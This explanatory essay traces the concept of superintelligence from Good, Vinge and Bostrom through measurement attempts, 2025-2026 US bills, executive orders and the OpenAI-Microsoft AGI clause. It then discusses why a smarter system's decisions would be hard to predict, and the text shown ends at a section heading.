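# Superintelligence: what the term means, and why unpredictable decisions matter for governance and investors

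## What does "superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually pictured as an AI system, that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. For decades the idea was discussed mostly by a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers, but it has since entered business and politics. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a company called Safe Superintelligence, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and in 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

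Much of the practical worry about superintelligence concerns prediction. If a system reasons better than any person in every field, people may be unable to work out beforehand what it will decide, even when they know its goal. That is awkward for legislators, courts, insurers and investors, who all need to anticipate, at least roughly, what the things they regulate or pay for will do. How far the worry is justified depends partly on what "superintelligence" means, and the writers who shaped the term did not all use it in exactly the same way.

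### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good (1964) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people are capable of. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

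Good was partly answering people who thought the project pointless. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be poor value, but guessed that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost, though he gave no calculation. Another writer had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

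Nearly thirty years later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He quoted Good's definition and then widened it. Superhuman intelligence might come from a computer program, but also from a large computer network together with its users, from human-computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or from biological improvements to the human brain.

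Vinge also separated two things that Good had run together. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: would a thousand years of dog life add up to a single human insight? Most speculation, he thought, had confined itself to the faster mind, and the other case was the one to think about. (His more famous claim, that the future beyond such minds is unknowable, does not follow from the definition and needs an argument of its own.)

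The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current meaning. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among those fields, as well as creative work in science. A machine that calculates brilliantly but has poor social skills would therefore not qualify. The definition allows the intellect to take any physical form, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

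All three writers also forecast when superintelligence would arrive, but their definitions don't depend on those forecasts. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge said he would be surprised to see superhuman intelligence before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom made a case for expecting it in the first third of this century.

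### Reading the definition closely

The definition in general use today comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It covers an intellect of any kind, provided it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as Fitch quoted the definition when he interviewed Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*.

The phrase "greatly exceeds" excludes a system that beats the best experts only narrowly, or only on most days. The definition gives no number for the margin, and it is hard to see what the unit would be in a field such as diplomacy. "Cognitive performance" covers what the intellect can work out, not what it is made of or whether it feels anything.

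The definition's main restriction is "virtually all domains", which excludes any machine that is brilliant in one field and useless in the rest. "Virtually" allows for the odd exception, so a system that outclassed every scientist, general and novelist would still count if it judged perfume no better than people do. "Of interest" is less precise, because the definition doesn't say whose interest matters or list the fields. That vagueness does little harm in a philosophy book, though it may do more in a statute.

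The comparison with "humans" is also vaguer than in the earlier definitions. Good meant the cleverest individual, as did Bostrom in 1998. The later wording could mean that, or it could mean humanity with its knowledge pooled. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, uses the demanding sense, in which a superintelligence performs better than "any and all humans".

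Arbital also requires a superintelligence's performance to be strongly superhuman *or else at least optimal* in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" clause covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where no intellect could greatly exceed humans because a careful person already plays perfectly and perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. The same article notes that the game on paper is fully explorable but a real game against a real person is not, since a player can distract or bribe an opponent. A domain that looks closed may therefore allow moves that its rules don't list, and a stronger intellect could use them to gain an advantage.

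### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a short reference entry by Pablo, defines the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. At ten thousand times biological speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times biological speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

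The argument that such speeds are possible starts with hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that digital components can run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These ratios do not translate directly into speed of thought, as Good had already recognized. He expected computers to reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but the brain does so much of its work in parallel that he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do the same.

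A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo require that the group's overall performance vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A hypothetical example is a research institute staffed by a million copies of one capable AI program, each working on a different part of a problem and sharing its memories with the others. Companies and academic fields are much weaker collective intelligences. This later view is somewhat at odds with Bostrom's 1998 remark that companies are not intellects, since it allows a group to count as a superintelligence if it performs well enough.

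The collective form has limits because it suits tasks that people can split into parts, and communication between the parts takes time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shoplifter at Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react at once, but the company contributes only the procedures and incentives it worked out months or years before. It is also uncertain how much a larger group adds. One commenter on the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and that adding researchers now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter had not put the underlying counts online, and either explanation would fit them, so the exchange mainly shows that a million copies of a researcher might not do a million times as much research.

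Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". This is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. It is the hardest of the forms to illustrate, because a person could not fully grasp a true example. Bostrom uses the gap between people and other animals as an analogy. People use language and plan years ahead, and a dog would not learn to do either even if it had more time. A quality superintelligence would surpass people roughly as people surpass dogs, and could carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, however long they take.

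The forms differ in what they could do directly, but Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

### How it differs from neighbouring terms

A narrow superhuman system outperforms every human in one domain but not in general. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recall that people treated chess as the epitome of intelligence until Deep Blue won, and they mention the suspicion that a skill stops counting as intelligence once researchers learn how to program it. This shifting standard is a reason to be wary of inferring general intelligence from any single feat.

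Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Its distinguishing feature is breadth. Arbital gives the example of a bee that can build a hive and a beaver that can build a dam, neither of which can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. People can, because they learn new domains and connect them. An AGI would have that ability at roughly the human level, and a superintelligence would have it at a far higher level.

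The term "AI agent" describes how a system operates. An agent acts over many steps to complete a task with little human input, and it may be mediocre at the task. A superintelligence need not be an agent. Arbital describes hypothetical "advanced nonagents", powerful programs that do not run through the usual loop of observing, learning, modelling consequences, acting and observing the results. A program that only answered questions might be one. Most arguments about a superintelligence's decisions assume an agent, because an agent would be making those decisions.

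Recursive self-improvement is the process behind Good's explosion, in which a system improves its own design and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Whether the gains grow or shrink depends on *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before it. If *r* is one half, the gains shrink each round and their total never exceeds twice the first gain. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and Arbital's term "intelligence explosion" applies only to a process in which *r* stays above 1 for a while. The definition of superintelligence doesn't specify *r*. It doesn't require self-improvement either, since human engineers might build a superintelligence through years of ordinary work.

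A terminal goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. For a chess program whose terminal goal is winning, capturing a rook is only a means. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers neither, so a superintelligence could in principle be well or badly aligned, and it need not be malicious. Good's proviso about docility makes sense only if a machine's ability does not determine its disposition, and Vinge could imagine both human extinction and a universe of "benevolent gods". Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, also explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences, and *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* does the same for both AGI and superintelligence.

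### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

No AI system known in October 2026 meets Bostrom's definition. The strongest ones match or beat experts in some fields but still need help with fairly ordinary work in others. The number of fields where they match experts is growing quickly, as progress in mathematics shows. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of research-level problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026, meaning that the best scores are now too near the top for it to measure further progress. But Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight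 hours had still needed human intervention.

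## Is the term precise enough for a law or a contract?

The word "superintelligence" is not precise enough on its own for a law or a contract. A regulator or judge has to decide whether a particular system qualifies, often while two sides dispute the answer, and someone's money or liberty may depend on the result. Bostrom's definition works well enough in a philosophical argument, where nobody has to make that decision. Most people who have drafted working documents about advanced AI have tied the consequences to something easier to check.

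### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks better drafting would not solve the problem. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator is much better at arithmetic than its owner, but in Kelly's view neither ranks above people in overall intelligence, because no such ranking exists. He also thought that engineers always face trade-offs, and doubted that a general-purpose mind could beat specialized ones at their own work.

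In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that human intelligence seems to be a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and common sense. If so, intelligence may not be a separate component that engineers could isolate and increase. She also warned against treating success at a narrow task as a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence.

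A good reply to Kelly is that we don't need a single scale to rank a system above a person if it is ahead on every dimension that matters. Suppose someone scores a person and a machine on a hundred abilities, and the machine does better on all of them. Any weighted average with positive weights will then put the machine ahead. The choice of weights can change which one ranks higher only if each is better at something, as with a chess engine and a diplomat. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, so it avoids most of the trouble Kelly describes.

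Kelly's point about trade-offs is more about whether anyone could build such a system. A car also trades speed against load, but it beats a horse at both because it has much more energy available. Mitchell's doubt is similar. If common sense turns out to depend on something like emotion, a system that outperformed people in every area would need some equivalent. That could make it much harder to build, but it would not make the description meaningless.

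The reply still leaves the drafter to list the abilities and decide what "virtually all" permits. A machine might lead in 95 domains out of 100 and trail in the other five, and whether that matters depends heavily on which five they are. Today's AI systems already have this kind of uneven profile.

### Attempts to measure it

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed many informal definitions and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

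Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

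Nobody can compute this number exactly, partly because the sum has infinitely many terms, but mainly because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that searches through all possible strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program under a billion bits can print that string, so the first program can't exist. Researchers can estimate a score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011, but two experts in a courtroom could draw different samples and reach different scores.

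The formula's weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies with the language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a sufficiently odd choice of language can push a mediocre agent's score close to the maximum, and they concluded that the measure is subjective. The formula therefore doesn't resolve Kelly's objection about the many dimensions of intelligence, since people can still disagree about the weights.

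A result in the same paper limits the reply to Kelly. Across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any foolish move, some imaginable environment rewards it and punishes the sensible alternative. A machine can therefore be ahead on every dimension only if people first restrict the list to dimensions they care about. This makes Bostrom's vague phrase "of interest" essential to his definition, although it is the part a court would find hardest to apply.

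Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rated systems by how they compare with people, and kept separate columns for narrow and general systems:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
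| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

To reach level 5, "artificial superintelligence", a general system must outperform everyone at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as a level 1 general system and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a level 5 narrow system.

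A lawyer can work with a percentile, but the scale also needs a set of tasks, and Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply one. They proposed a "living benchmark" that would add new tasks over time. This makes sense for research, since AI systems can quickly outgrow a fixed test, as they did with the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But it is awkward for the parties to a contract, who would be agreeing to a test that somebody else could later change. The scale's top level is also easier to meet than Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it requires no particular margin over the best human.

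### What happens when the word enters a bill

Three questions help in judging any text that uses "superintelligence" or a similar term: what does it measure, who decides whether a system qualifies, and what follows from that decision?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, is clear only about measurement. It covers AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's wording. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They don't name anyone to judge when either condition is met. A petition doesn't need such a judge, and the loose wording probably made it easier for people as different as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the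 political strategist Steve Bannon to sign.

A ban on development also has to take effect before the system exists, when nobody can test what the system can do. An inspector looking at a half-trained model would need to predict its eventual abilities, which developers themselves often find difficult.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose such a ban in US law. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. It also covers AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A system that lacks the human-level capabilities still qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have them.

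This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's. "Match" covers a system that is only as good as people, so the ban would reach AGI, and "a broad range" is far less than virtually all domains. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some systems on sale in 2026 already qualify, and a defence lawyer could reply that they still fail at ordinary work. The ambiguity is serious because an individual could face up to 20 years in prison and a company a "corporate death penalty". US courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The summary does name a decision-maker, a new cabinet-level agency, which would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The full bill may well define the term more tightly than its summary.

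The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence. An unofficial summary by CongressDocket lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the elements of the definition. But the bill's testing programme applies to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Department of Energy would test these systems for dangerous behaviour, and the fine for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

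Counting operations is more practical than measuring intelligence because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an auditor can check it against records of the chips and running time. However, computation is only a rough guide to ability. If engineers find a more efficient training method, a system below the threshold may outperform older systems above it. The bill partly allows for this. In the text published by U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law. This prevents the Secretary from changing the definition alone, but it also makes the definition slow to update in a field that changes quickly.

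The senators also define an "adverse AI incident" by what happens. The examples in AGORA's copy of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) include a loss-of-control scenario and a threat to critical infrastructure. An investigator could establish that an AI system had threatened a power grid without determining how intelligent the system was.

Neither proposal is law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter lists no later action. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. The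 definitions could change considerably before anyone votes on them.

### When a government renames AI

The US executive branch has given "superintelligence" a different meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

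The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, takes its definition of "Super Intelligence" from an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter or a program that suggests films would qualify. The federal term therefore covers software already on most people's phones, although nothing has ever met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

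That meaning may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition reflecting the capabilities of the most advanced systems. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the statute. A new definition could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one. Until then, "super intelligence" in a contract that doesn't define it could mean almost any software that makes predictions, or a hypothetical machine that outthinks humanity.

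On the same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

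Despite its title, the Accord doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a superintelligence. The passages in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* concern companies that train and deploy "frontier models", but define neither that phrase nor superintelligence. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026. They will aim to hold the first board committee review by January 31, 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

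The missing definition matters less to the signatories, who all know that the Accord means them, than to other companies. The text calls on *every* company that trains and deploys frontier models to do the same as the signatories, but a smaller developer has no threshold for checking whether it is included. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor either. Still, the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking its public promises. Such a case would depend on whether the company did what it had promised, and the agency would not need to prove anything about superintelligence.

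Diplomats have been able to arrange talks without agreeing on the term. After Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a series of talks, and may even help, since each government can use the name it prefers, but it would be dangerous in a treaty that limited what either side could build. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) avoids the problem in its opening paragraphs by referring to "advanced artificial intelligence" and "frontier models".

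### The contract that depended on AGI

The best evidence of how such a term works in a contract comes from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Starting in 2019, Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received rights to use its technology. Those rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. This gave the decision to an interested party, since an early declaration would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

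The companies also tried a financial measure. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to verify than intelligence, but it depends on more than what a system can do. An unremarkable product might meet the test because it had a monopoly, and a brilliant system would fail if its owner gave it away.

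In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to confidential research. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue until 2032 either way, so the companies had already reduced how much depended on the definition. They did not publish the test that the panel would apply.

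The companies amended the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Both companies were well advised and had a great deal at stake, yet after spending years on a clause about AGI, they stopped using it to determine the payments. AGI is, if anything, easier to test for than superintelligence, because it requires only roughly human performance.

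Across these texts, the ones with the most workable tests are those that measure something other than intelligence.

| Text | What it measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Performance against all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody in particular | No legal effect |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Training computation, for the testing duty | Energy Department; Congress must approve a new threshold | Federal testing, with fines for non-compliance |
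| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposal) | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or ability to disempower humanity | A new federal agency | Prohibition, destruction of the system, prison |
| White House Accord | No stated threshold | Each company | Voluntary controls and audits |
| US-China dialogue | Nothing | The two governments | Talks |
| OpenAI-Microsoft, 2025 terms | AGI, by an unpublished test | An expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration | End of revenue sharing and some research rights |
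| OpenAI-Microsoft payments, 2026 terms | Dates and amounts paid | Ordinary accounting | Payments end in 2030 or at the cap |

### What companies mean by it

Companies have more freedom when they describe their own ambitions. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* presents Meta's goal as an AI that helps each person pursue their own aims, such as creating things or being a better friend. This describes whom the system would serve but not how capable it must be, so a very good assistant could fit most of the description.

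Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He means very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits, and his examples include systems for particular fields such as medicine. In Bostrom's terms, a system that was superb at diagnosis but useless elsewhere would be a narrow superhuman system. Suleyman also makes good behaviour part of the definition, whereas Bostrom leaves alignment out. Investors can learn from the label what Microsoft hopes to build, but it is no evidence that the resulting system would stay under control.

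Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. This definition is more specific than the other companies' and falls between AGI and superintelligence. It would still be hard to judge whether a system meets it, because there is no Nobel Prize for programming and the "relevant fields" are not fully specified.

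The government's renaming could soon extend to these companies' financial documents. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, will make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. If the SEC required the term under the current federal definition, a retailer that forecasts demand with machine learning would have to tell its shareholders that it uses super intelligence, and companies trying to build the kind that Bostrom described would need another name for it.

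## Why would a superintelligence's decisions be hard to predict?

People would struggle to predict the decisions of a system that met Bostrom's definition. Writers usually explain why with a chess computer, but the idea began in fiction. Vinge once submitted a story about a greater-than-human intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To give a character a brilliant plan, a novelist has to think of the plan first.

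### If you could predict Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* claims that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

If you play chess worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict the exact move it would make in every position. If you could, you could enter a tournament, play the move Deep Blue would make at every turn, and play as well as the machine that beat Kasparov.

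The engineers who built Deep Blue also faced this problem. They wanted a program that played better chess than they did, which meant they could not foresee its moves. Better documentation would not have helped. If they had been able to predict every move, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

The principle applies only when perfect play is out of reach, which rules out tic-tac-toe, and when the predictor works without machine aid, since anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could consult it. The principle also concerns *exact* moves. Even a beginner can predict part of a chess game, such as when a player in check has only one legal move. Partial prediction may not help much, though, because someone who foresees 36 of Deep Blue's 40 moves could easily lose because of the other four.

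### Unsure of the move, sure of the winner

An observer who can't predict an agent's individual decisions may still be able to predict the outcome. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't tell whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. To be confident, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way, but he doesn't need a map or even to know where in the city they started.

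Yudkowsky then imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, because he would guess that either player will make the move that looks best to him, Yudkowsky. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result. This state of mind, in which an observer is less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the outcome it will reach, is called Vingean uncertainty.

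The two kinds of confidence can be far apart. Suppose an observer tries to predict each of Deep Blue's 40 moves in a game, just before it is played, and has a 50% chance of being right each time. That is quite good, since a typical position in the middle of a game offers 30 or more legal moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is about one in 1.1 trillion.

The same observer can be 99% sure that Deep Blue will win, based on the players' records. In the Elo chess rating system, an 800-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of 99% (counting a draw as half a win). The formula uses no information about how either side plays.

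Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random, using the probabilities in the observer's own forecast of Deep Blue's move. Suppose the observer gives one move a 50% chance, another 30% and a third 15%, and spreads the last 5% over moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue has found something in one of them. RandomBlue then plays the first of these moves half the time, the second 30% of the time, and so on. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players.

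Over 40 moves, each player will make about two that look like blunders. Deep Blue's are probably better than they look, because its search rated them above every alternative. RandomBlue's come from a random draw, so they are probably as bad as they look, and two real blunders a game are enough to lose to most competent opponents. The observer should therefore expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, despite having made exactly the same predictions about their moves.

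A more extreme version uses an observer who knows only the rules of chess. White has 20 legal first moves, so this observer gives each a 5% chance. Exactly one of them will be played, so moves given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, which makes the forecast well calibrated. But a player who used these probabilities to choose a move would be moving at random.

This gap between the forecast of the moves and the forecast of the result exists because the observer's computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, the observer could follow every line of play to the end, see which odd-looking moves were blunders, and assign those moves zero probability. The two forecasts would then be consistent. How unpredictable Deep Blue's moves are therefore depends on the observer, and a stronger observer would find them more predictable.

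### Is it enough to know the goal?

We can predict that Deep Blue will win only if we know that it plays to win. In an essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is much harder to know the goals of more general systems. They accept that nobody needs to predict every output of a safe system, but they object to the suggestion that people can skip prediction and just make sure that the system has the right goal.

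Their objection depends on what a goal is. A goal may be shorthand for what a system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits eat them. In that case, anyone who claims to know the goal has already assumed a prediction of the behaviour. If a system instead acquires its goal in training, its developers have no guarantee that it is the goal they intended. Engineers could in theory write a goal directly into the program, and knowing that goal would solve the problem. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to become generally intelligent.

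Calling the first case "circular" is a bit strong. Yudkowsky presumably learned what his friend wanted from how the friend had behaved before, and it isn't circular to expect a reliable person to stay reliable. The objection does show that we usually infer a system's goal from its past behaviour, and that this inference could fail when circumstances change. The observer's 99% confidence in Deep Blue is well founded because chess has a fixed aim and Deep Blue had a record of pursuing it, whereas a new general system would have neither a fixed aim nor a record of pursuing one.

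### Why a surprising move is probably a good one

A strange move by a strong chess player usually means that the observer has missed something, while the same move by a weak player would look like a mistake. If Deep Blue chose a move that the observer thought unlikely, its search must have rated that move above the one the observer expected. Either the expected move was worse than the observer thought or the chosen move was better.

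*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) applied this reasoning to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. Professionals watching the early games thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Human players try to build a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning, however small the margin, and the two aims can require different moves. Yudkowsky compared a spectator who claims to spot AlphaGo's errors to an investor who claims to see an exploitable pattern in share prices.

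Most people already accept that share prices are hard to predict, and a strong player's moves are hard to predict for a similar reason. Suppose a share costs $100 today and investors can see that it will be worth $110 next week. They will buy it at once, pushing the price up towards $110 today. The price then already reflects what they know, so only news they don't yet have can move it much next week. An ordinary investor therefore can't usually predict the direction, even though the price results from thousands of fairly sensible decisions. In the same way, a strong player's move already takes account of everything a weaker observer can see on the board, so if it differs from the observer's guess, the reason is something the observer can't see.

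This holds even if the share price or chess program is imperfect. Yudkowsky thought that human professionals couldn't tell where AlphaGo fell short, not that it played perfectly. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* similarly defines strategic efficiency relative to people, who cannot expect to think of a better strategy than the one an "efficient" agent selects, given its preferences and options. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the stock market as a rare existing example of something smarter than any one person across a broad domain. It recommends the same modesty towards a superintelligence, which may already have noticed any flaw that a person sees in its plan.

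People have good reason to defer to a system's strange decisions only if it has a record of success. They trust chess programs because those programs have beaten strong players in thousands of games, and market prices because many professionals have tried and failed to beat them. Without a similar record, a strange decision is much weaker evidence of hidden merit. If no record were needed, a seller could defend any bad product by claiming that customers weren't clever enough to understand it.

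### Yampolskiy's proof

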